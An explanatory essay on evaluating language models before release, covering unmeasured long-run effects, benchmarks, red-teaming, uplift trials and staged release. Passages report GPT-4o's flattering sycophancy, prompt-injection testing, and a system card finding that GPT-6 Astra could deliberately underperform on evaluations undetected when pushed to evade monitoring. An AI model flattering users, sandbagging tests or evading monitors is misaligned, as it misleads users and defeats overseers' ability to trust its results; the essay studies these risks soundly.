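# Evaluating language models before release when their long-run effects are unmeasured

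## What can be known about a language model before release

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing patterns learned from very large amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models. Before a company releases a new model to the public, its staff, and sometimes outside testers, check how the model behaves. An assessment of a model's behaviour or effects before release is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

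People use chatbots for years, and that use may change their skills, friendships, beliefs and health, as well as their schools and workplaces. A long-run effect is a change that appears only after months or years of use. When a developer decides whether to release a new model, nobody has observed its long-run effects.

### From training to retirement

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a language model. They first collect and filter text. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers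 make the base model usable by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that a program can check. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification. Finally, they add a chat window, web search and filters against harmful content, and release the complete system. Many developers publish their test results at release in a document called a system card.

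The product keeps changing after that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning before it answered. It also mistakenly reduced the reasoning time in a setting meant for harder questions, which it fixed on 4 February. When the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT that March, conversations people had begun with it continued automatically with newer models.

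Companies replace language models so quickly that a person who has used the same chatbot for two years has probably talked to several models. GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach ChatGPT's paying users on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI aims to remove it from chat on 23 December, five and a half months later, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's notices. The models listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* have lasted longer. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name, 5 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months.

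### What an evaluation can be about

Most pre-deployment evaluation examines a model's outputs, the text it produces in reply to chosen prompts. For example, if a student asks a chatbot to outline an essay, a tester can judge whether the outline is accurate and suitable. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and red-teaming (a search for inputs that make the model fail) both evaluate outputs.

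Testers can estimate how a model will behave in real use before its release, for instance by rerunning old conversations with the new model, but they cannot observe that behaviour until people use it. Real users ask half-finished questions, persist, and bring weeks of earlier chat to a conversation. A student might ask for an essay outline every week and, by the tenth week, ask for the essay itself.

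Evaluators cannot tell from a model's outlines, however many they read, whether a student who relies on them for two years will be able to plan an essay alone. Someone would have to test the student and, if the concern is what the school's grades still mean, study the school as well.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the unreliable link between pre-deployment tests and a system's usefulness or risk in the world. Much of that gap lies between a model's outputs and its behaviour in use. There is a further gap between behaviour and effects on people, and in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) doubt that better prediction can close it. They argue that social impacts arise when somebody uses a system in a particular setting, so every list of impacts drawn up from the model alone will be incomplete. They would move effort from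 forecasting harm to governing and monitoring deployment. Their short position paper has no new data, and its conclusion goes further than its premise requires. Because effects depend on the setting, a study done before release has to include the setting, but researchers can still do this for a few very common ones, such as homework.

### The kinds of long-run effect

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the effects of prolonged chatbot use into four kinds: socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical. The list is drawn from other people's studies and case reports. It shows which effects might occur and where to look for them, but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

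Socio-affective effects concern feelings and social habits. A user may form a bond with a chatbot, which can strengthen as the chatbot remembers more about what the user has said. In time, the user may rely on it instead of other people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattery. When OpenAI first removed the model in August 2025, the protests were strong enough that the company brought it back for paying subscribers.

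Cognitive effects concern skill and judgement. Skills fade through lack of practice, so the loss is not visible in any single session, where the task is simply done well. As a precedent, Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links satellite navigation to a decline in people's spatial skills. They also include misplaced trust, which can grow as users lose the habit of checking answers.

Epistemic effects are changes in what people believe and value. For example, someone with a distorted belief tells it to an agreeable chatbot, gets agreement, and returns with a stronger version of the belief. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which the accumulated conversation itself made a model's replies more delusional, although models handled the same content safely in a brief exchange. Persuasion can also be so gradual over many sessions that checking any single session would miss it.

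Clinical effects are harms to mental health, including compulsive use. For example, a person might use a chatbot for half an hour a day in spring and be unable to stop using it at night by autumn. The categories of effects overlap. Mitchell and colleagues classify delusions as epistemic effects, but a psychiatrist would surely call them clinical.

These four kinds mostly describe individuals, but institutions can change too. Bengio and colleagues note that widespread use of AI by students threatens the integrity and validity of existing academic assessments. Once many students might have had help with a take-home essay, an examiner can infer less from each essay about its author, even if that student wrote every word.

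Shared knowledge, the common stock of ideas and opinions a society draws on, can also change. If millions of people put the same political question to a handful of models, small shifts in the models' answers could together narrow the range of opinion in the population. Mitchell and colleagues list this possibility as ideological convergence. The direction of the effect is far from settled, though, since one of the three studies they cite for it has "polarize ideologically" in its title.

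### Rare, cumulative and systemic harm

Harms also differ in how they are spread over conversations, and this decides whether a bigger test would find them.

A rare harm is a harmful response that occurs in a very small share of conversations. More testing helps find rare harms, as long as the test conversations resemble real ones. If a model recommends a dangerous combination of medicines once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a test of a million should find about ten cases.

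Cumulative harm builds up over many conversations, each of which may look acceptable alone. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who refers to depressive thoughts ten times. Within a single conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions the same ten remarks may mean the person is in growing trouble. A tester who scores each conversation separately could pass all ten, and scoring more conversations the same way would not reveal the harm.

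Testers can learn more by giving the model a long history and checking whether its answers deteriorate. They can also have another language model play the user over many sessions. Mitchell and colleagues consider such simulations useful for studying dangers that would be unethical to test on people, but warn that simulated users start to behave unrealistically over long periods and cannot reveal risks absent from their training data. Simulations also cannot measure whether people lose skills by using the model, because simulated users have no skills of their own.

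Systemic harm arises from many people using the same systems. A thousand novelists might each get a better plot from a chatbot, be glad of it, and between them publish a thousand rather similar novels. None of their conversations contains the harm. A tester could measure how alike the model's suggestions are from one user to the next, which would be a useful warning, but whether the novels converge depends on what the novelists do with the suggestions. (The phrase has other meanings in policy. Bengio and colleagues apply "systemic risks" to anything that results from widespread deployment across society, job losses included, and point out that the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

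### Why long-run effects are unmeasured at release

The most obvious reason long-run effects are unmeasured before release is that measuring them takes too long. If a skill takes two years to fade, a study needs at least two years to observe the loss, and a developer decides on release long before that. The controlled trials of chatbot use that Mitchell and colleagues describe ran for three to twelve weeks.

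More time alone would not be enough to show that chatbots caused a change. Researchers also need to compare users with similar people who did not use chatbots, and with almost a billion users worldwide, such people are getting hard to find. Those who still abstain are likely to differ from users in age, work and attitude. Comparing countries has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries and probably less than a tenth in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but these places also differ in many other ways. Random assignment solves the problem for a few weeks, but over longer periods participants drop out, and few would agree to go without a tool that everyone around them is using. For systemic harm, there may be no unexposed group at all. When chatbot use devalues grades, for example, it also affects students who avoid chatbots.

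Models are also retired before long studies of their users can finish. A two-year study of GPT-5.6 Sol's users that began on the model's first day in ChatGPT would end about eighteen months after the model's planned removal. Anthropic lists lost access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring models. OpenAI sometimes keeps a model available to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT, as it did with GPT-5.5, so researchers may still be able to test a model after its ordinary users have moved on. A long study can therefore measure only the effect of using a succession of chatbots. How well its findings apply to the next model depends on the effect. Findings about weakened skills should apply fairly well, because any competent assistant might weaken a skill by doing the work for the user. Findings about attachment to one model's manner probably apply less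 well.

Private companies hold most records of ordinary long-term use, so outside researchers rely largely on transcripts that users publish or donate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

This problem predates language models. Technology assessment, the study of what new technologies will do to society, took shape in the 1960s, and David Collingridge described its best-known difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Genus and Stirling (2018) quote his description in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The information problem is that while people can still control a new technology, they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. The power problem is that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

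The two halves share a cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Building it in this way also makes it hard to change. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

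The power problem remains even though companies retire models every few months. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, although users' objections may delay it. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o after some subscribers said they needed more time to move their work elsewhere and preferred its style. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after a delay of about six months, when, by The Decoder's account, 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Users were complaining again in November, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, but the retirement date stood. The problem remains because people have built habits and working methods around chatbots in general, and they will carry these over to the next model. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run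 a copy.

Collingridge looked for remedies other than better forecasting. Those that Genus and Stirling draw from his work include keeping several options open, preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, and managing entrenchment before it sets in. They add that knowledge of a whole class of similar decisions may help people avoid big mistakes even when they lack knowledge of the particular technology. This gives some reason to study old chatbots when evaluating new ones.

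People disagree about what evidence a release needs. Some hold that thorough tests of the model are enough, because the results are available before the decision and concern the model being released. Others favour staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, measures what happens in use, and decides at each step whether to continue. The most demanding view is that developers should have evidence of effects on people, from trials or comparable studies, before they release a model to the general public.

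## The case for deciding on tests of the model

Tests of the model itself take days or weeks, so they can keep pace with releases, unlike long studies of users. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, ten weeks later.

Tests are also repeatable. A tester can give two models the same 1,000 prompts, and any difference in the answers, beyond chance, comes from the models. If two groups of users tried the models instead, differences in the users' age, mood and purpose could also affect the results. Testing also avoids putting users at risk. A tester can pose as a suicidal teenager a thousand times without a bad answer hurting anyone, and the developer has time to fix the model before release.

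The argument is strongest for harms that can't be undone. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws without human guidance (Fortune, 2026). If a company released such a model to everyone to see what happened, criminals could steal a hospital's patient records in the first week, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not recover them.

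Testing a very capable model can itself harm outsiders, though, even before the model has any users. Fortune reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model played a part in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with stricter controls on training and evaluation.

The case for deciding on tests of the model holds only if the most serious harms follow closely from what a model can do and is willing to do, since testers can check both before release. The tests do not have to predict all of a model's effects on society. This close link is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons but doubtful for loneliness.

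### Building a safety benchmark

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally. Its staff first have to define the harm category in terms a marker can apply. OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trains the model not to present itself to under-18s as a substitute for real-world relationships. A reply telling a lonely 15-year-old that he doesn't need friends would clearly fail that standard.

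Next they need prompts, which they can write themselves or draw from real conversations. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks represent difficult examples from real use. OpenAI introduced them because recent models were scoring near the maximum on an older set, and built them around cases that its existing models handled imperfectly. Such a set is good for distinguishing a strong model from a slightly stronger one. OpenAI points out that the error rates on these prompts do not show how often ordinary users get a bad answer.

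The prompts should include harmless requests too. A model that refused every question about medicines would get a perfect safety score but be useless to a nurse. OpenAI therefore plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on earlier models on both.

Someone then has to mark the replies. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often give another language model written instructions and use it as the grader, as OpenAI did in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Because a grader that is too lenient would inflate every score, developers can check it by having experts mark a sample of the same replies.

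The developer should choose a threshold, the score that the model has to reach, before running the test. Suppose the threshold is 95 percent and the model responds acceptably to 960 of 1,000 prompts. The model passes with a score of 96 percent, but the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so its true rate could be just below the threshold. OpenAI mainly compares Astra's results on safety benchmarks with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra did as well or better on all of them. This is a weaker standard than a fixed threshold, because a model could meet it and still do poorly if its predecessor did poorly.

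Repeatability has limits in practice. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and datasets over time, and cautions against comparing scores from different system cards. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, it corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original run. The error was easy to fix, but the correction came too late to inform the release decision. A score can also mislead if, for example, the prompts don't test for the harm they are named after or were in the model's training data.

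### Running a red-team campaign

A benchmark detects only the failures its makers thought to test for. Red-teamers search for others, and two papers from 2022 show the two main ways to do this.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make models behave badly in open-ended conversations. The workers made 38,961 attempts. Among models trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences, larger ones were harder to attack. The other types showed no such trend. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, so the findings depended heavily on the habits of a few people.

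In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, used programs instead of human testers. One language model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged 3.7 percent of the replies as offensive, more than 18,000 in all. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke failures, the rate rose above 40 percent, but the questions became less varied. Programs can search far more widely than people, but they find only the failures that their classifier can detect.

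A testing campaign today usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system or be harmed by using it, and what they know and want. The threat model determines which testers to recruit, such as clinicians for self-harm or security specialists for network intrusion. The budget sets the testers' hours, the number of attempts they may make, and their access, such as whether they test the model alone or with its filters. Testers log every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, with the model's version and settings, so that other staff can reproduce a failure or see how thoroughly testers searched when they found none.

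A model is more likely to fail the more times an attacker tries. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the model resists all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 percent, the model resists a single attempt 99 percent of the time, but it resists 100 attempts in a row only 37 percent of the time. For one of Astra's tests, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the attacker's budget.

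OpenAI also tested whether instructions hidden in material that Astra reads, such as a web page, could divert it from the user's request. The average rate of resistance rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. If attempts were independent and equally difficult, the chance of withstanding 100 of them would rise from about 2 percent to 81 percent. Real attempts vary in difficulty, and they are not independent because a persistent attacker learns from failure.

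After testers find a failure, developers can train the model further or add a filter, then retest. A developer can easily overestimate a repair if it trains the model on the attempts that succeeded, because the model may learn to recognise those and remain open to others. OpenAI tries to guard against this by taking half the prompts in its fixed sets from an attacking program it had not used to produce training data. It also reruns attacks from earlier campaigns, since later training can undo a repair.

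### Measuring what a model adds

A model that gives dangerous information may not make anyone more dangerous, because the same information may be in a library. An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task when they have the model. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. One group has ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the other also has the model. Graders who do not know which group a person was in score the results, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores.

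The result is almost impossible to interpret without a comparison group that uses only ordinary tools. If people with the model score 60 out of 100, the model has made a large difference when the comparison group scores 20 and hardly any when it scores 58. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial in which OpenAI recruited 50 biologists and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, only a large effect would have reached significance.

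Developers sometimes ask people to estimate the difference a model makes instead. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes such an exercise from Anthropic's system card for the two models. Participants worked on scenarios about rare earths and about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours available.

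People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, and the same developers might well be faster with them today, but that is no reason to think people now judge their own gains more accurately.

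Researchers also have to decide whether the ordinary tools they compare a new model with include existing chatbots. A developer needs the comparison done both ways. Including last year's chatbots shows what this release changes, but each release may add only a little even when the total over several years is large. To judge how much danger has built up, researchers have to exclude chatbots altogether, although this attributes to the new model abilities that people already have.

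### From results to a decision

Large developers have policies that tie test results to precautions, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies name categories of severe harm, define one or more levels of capability in each, and set out the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches a level. Staff run tests to judge whether a model has reached one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups tests by level, with one group for assessing "High" biological capability and another for assessing "Critical". OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for AI self-improvement and for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

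If a model stays below the levels that matter, the company can release it normally. If the model exceeds them, the company can restrict access, add safeguards or wait. Anthropic tried several of these options in 2026. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's capabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In November it offered its newest model in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedicine must apply to use Mythos 5.2.

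Assigning a level based on test scores takes a good deal of judgement. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major system card, complains that Anthropic gathers a mass of data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, including the decision that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the second biology threshold, but he wants Anthropic to disclose what score would have changed its decision. This is a fair request, because if a company never names that score, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests constrained its decision.

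### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, shows the whole process. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's 7 August announcement that, after internal tests, it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It took these steps because it could not show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, though it had not yet shown that the model was dangerous. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain test when the possible harm is severe.

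OpenAI later concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and released it less than four weeks after the announcement. The rating changed the terms of the release. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. It also added monitoring for harmful actions by Astra itself during tool use.

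According to the system card, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. This is a problem for deciding on tests alone, because a low score for a dangerous capability may reflect deliberate underperformance. But OpenAI found this ability mostly by instructing the model to use it, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

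The card also reports several tests of how Astra treats vulnerable users. OpenAI ran difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. It repeated them with a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, so it has at least begun to test for harm that accumulates. For users under 18, it scored six categories: sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on restricted goods and challenges. OpenAI also ran mental health tests in which simulated users pressured the model.

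All these tests measure the model's replies or actions. A better score on emotional reliance means that Astra's replies broke OpenAI's rules on the subject less often, but it is not evidence that fewer teenagers came to rely on Astra. The chapters on model safety, health and hallucinations contain no test of whether students learn less, adults lose skills, or users' opinions grow more alike.

Wellbeing also counts for less in the decision to release a model. The GPT-6.2 card lists three tracked capability categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A doubtful result in one of these can delay a release, as it did for Astra. Emotional reliance is not among them, so a bad score on it might lead OpenAI to retrain the model but would not cross any threshold in its framework.

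### Testers from outside

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so developers also invite outsiders to test it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and how well people can monitor it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, also tested Astra's alignment. Government institutes do not sell models, and they can use official knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private tester may lack.

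Outsiders need more than a public account to test models well. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 versions of AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulations more realistic by sharing anonymised information about how real users seek such support. The two companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce study how their chatbot apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators test. Transluce reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggle with less clear-cut requests, such as those for stories or role-play about suicide. These models were already public, so the evaluation could inform only later releases.

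In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced agreements to bring testers inside the companies. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

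A company's requests to delay a report may matter more than its redactions. If the report appears two months late, the company will probably have released the model already and may have replaced it. The agreed scope also matters, because assessors with permission to study deception can't switch to studying teenagers' attachment to the model.

Critics can still use findings published by outside groups to challenge a company's judgement. In early November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later, Mowshowitz cited the estimate when he disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Without METR's figure, he would have had to argue from Anthropic's numbers alone.

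### Slow effects and quick proxies

No test in a system card lasts long enough to show a slow effect. People who favour deciding on tests reply that testers can look for the behaviour that causes it, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. It may take months of agreement to entrench a false belief, but a tester can see the agreement in a single reply. The tester can ask a factual question neutrally, ask it again with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer moves towards the mistake. This count is a surrogate outcome, a quickly measured result used in place of a slower one that matters more.

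In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had no specific pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although some of its expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off.

Developers have extended their tests since then. In October 2025, OpenAI added sets of prompts on emotional reliance and mental health. A year later, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) described a benchmark that OpenAI made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday difficulties as well as the emergencies that most earlier tests concentrated on. Two weeks later, OpenAI included the benchmark in its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Such tests can lead developers to fix problems before release. Anthropic's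 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model's responses about self-harm had become worse, and that Anthropic largely corrected them before release by changing the model's standing instructions. Test results are not always clear, however. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with mixed results on tests of harmlessness and wellbeing, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

A new test is quick to run once it exists, but developers tend to build one only after somebody has noticed the harm. OpenAI added its test prompts on emotional reliance when ChatGPT had been public for almost three years, after people's use of earlier models had, in effect, revealed the problem.

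A proxy's usefulness also depends on how closely it is linked to the long-run effect. The link is fairly direct for sycophancy and false beliefs but weaker for emotional reliance, because a chatbot could urge a lonely man to call his friends and still be such pleasant company that he never does. It is hard even to choose a proxy for lost skills. A tester can count how often a chatbot gives a student hints instead of a finished outline, but some students might learn more from studying a good outline than from struggling with hints. Only research on students could settle that. Once researchers had established the link, developers could run the cheap test on each new model without repeating the research, as long as new models affected students in the same way as those in the study.

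## The case for releasing in stages and learning from use

Testers can check only for harms somebody has thought of, and many harms depend on who uses a model and how. A tester who reads a chatbot's cover letters before release may find nothing wrong with them, but an employer who receives 3,000 equally good ones can no longer use them to decide whom to interview.

Supporters of staged release argue that developers should release a model early, but to few people at first. A flaw that harms one user in 1,000 would harm about ten people in a first stage of 10,000 users, but a million in a product with a billion users. After each stage, the developer can fix the flaws it has found, widen access or stop. This can also ease Collingridge's dilemma, because the developer learns from the model's use while few people depend on it.

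### Predictable on average, surprising in detail

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gave a technical reason to expect surprises. Developers can forecast a model's average performance well, measuring it by the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts text. As they increase computing power *C*, along with model size and training data, the loss *L* falls along a smooth curve, roughly *L* = *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to earlier models. A company can therefore estimate a larger model's average improvement before paying to train it.

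Particular abilities can appear much more abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 percent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80 percent of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, which is harder for a single day than for a season.

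Uses are hard to predict too. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject. The researchers also asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. The largest model was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the prompts mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

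These examples only partly support learning from use. Testers could have checked addition on the finished model, and the researchers discovered its ability to predict reoffending without releasing anything. But testers can't list everything they should check, and millions of users will try things that no tester would. The findings also count against staging a release by model size, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, experience with a small model is a poor guide to a larger one.

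### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

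OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the full timeline:

| Date (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector of generated text |
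| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Between release stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed generated news, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied the detection of generated text. Under the standard agreement, partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it their papers 30 days before submitting them. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

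The Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of ten. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model. But that approach compares each version only with the one before. The largest version scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version released in May, more than four times the gain that OpenAI cited.

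Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing, including white supremacist and jihadist texts, and the model produced consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical detector would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. On a website with a million genuine posts a day, a detector that mistook 5 percent of human writing for machine text would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

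OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working tools for doing so and no actual cases of misuse. They acknowledged that they might not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. OpenAI concluded that it had seen useful applications and minimal evidence of planned misuse, and released the full model.

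Most of the detailed evidence came from private access rather than the public stages. The Cornell and Middlebury teams could study the largest version because OpenAI had shared it with them privately. The public stages turned up useful applications, such as code completion, and no visible misuse. They could show little more because OpenAI published the weights each time, which let people run GPT-2 unobserved on their own computers.

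By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to show other developers a complete staged release. By then, withholding the last version would probably have protected very few people.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Developers now usually release the same model to more and more people, so they don't have to judge a large model by a small one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a range of release methods, which differ in how well the developer can see what happens and undo it.

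| Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Nearly every session, but staff differ from the public | Access and settings, but not actions the model has already taken outside the company |
| Chosen research partners | Partners' reports, and logs if the model stays on the developer's servers | Access, but not knowledge already gained |
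| Approved organisations | Logs of mostly specialised work | Access, one customer at a time |
| The public, through a hosted service | Conversations in great numbers, but rarely their effects on people's lives | The model and its settings, but not users' habits |
| Anyone, through downloadable weights | What users choose to publish | Almost nothing, since copies remain in use |

The biggest change in a staged release comes at the last step, when the weights become public, and this can happen by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days. A staged release therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure until it chooses to publish them.

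Restricted access became more important in 2026. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Fable 5.2 public but limited Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. It can learn from these organisations how Mythos 5.2 helps people who defend networks or study disease, but it will learn little about how criminals or teenagers would use the model, because it chose the organisations for their legitimate, specialist work. Restricting access limits exposure to dangerous abilities, but it becomes a stage in a wider release only if Anthropic decides what evidence would justify opening Mythos 5.2 to more people.

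The choice of early users also affects what people can learn from a staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during staged release and suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access. If the developer chose, auditors might worry about losing access next time if they published unflattering results. A board could also pick users the developer might overlook, such as a care home or a rural school.

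### OpenAI's doctrine of iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it argued that society would adjust better if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) arrived gradually rather than suddenly. It wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

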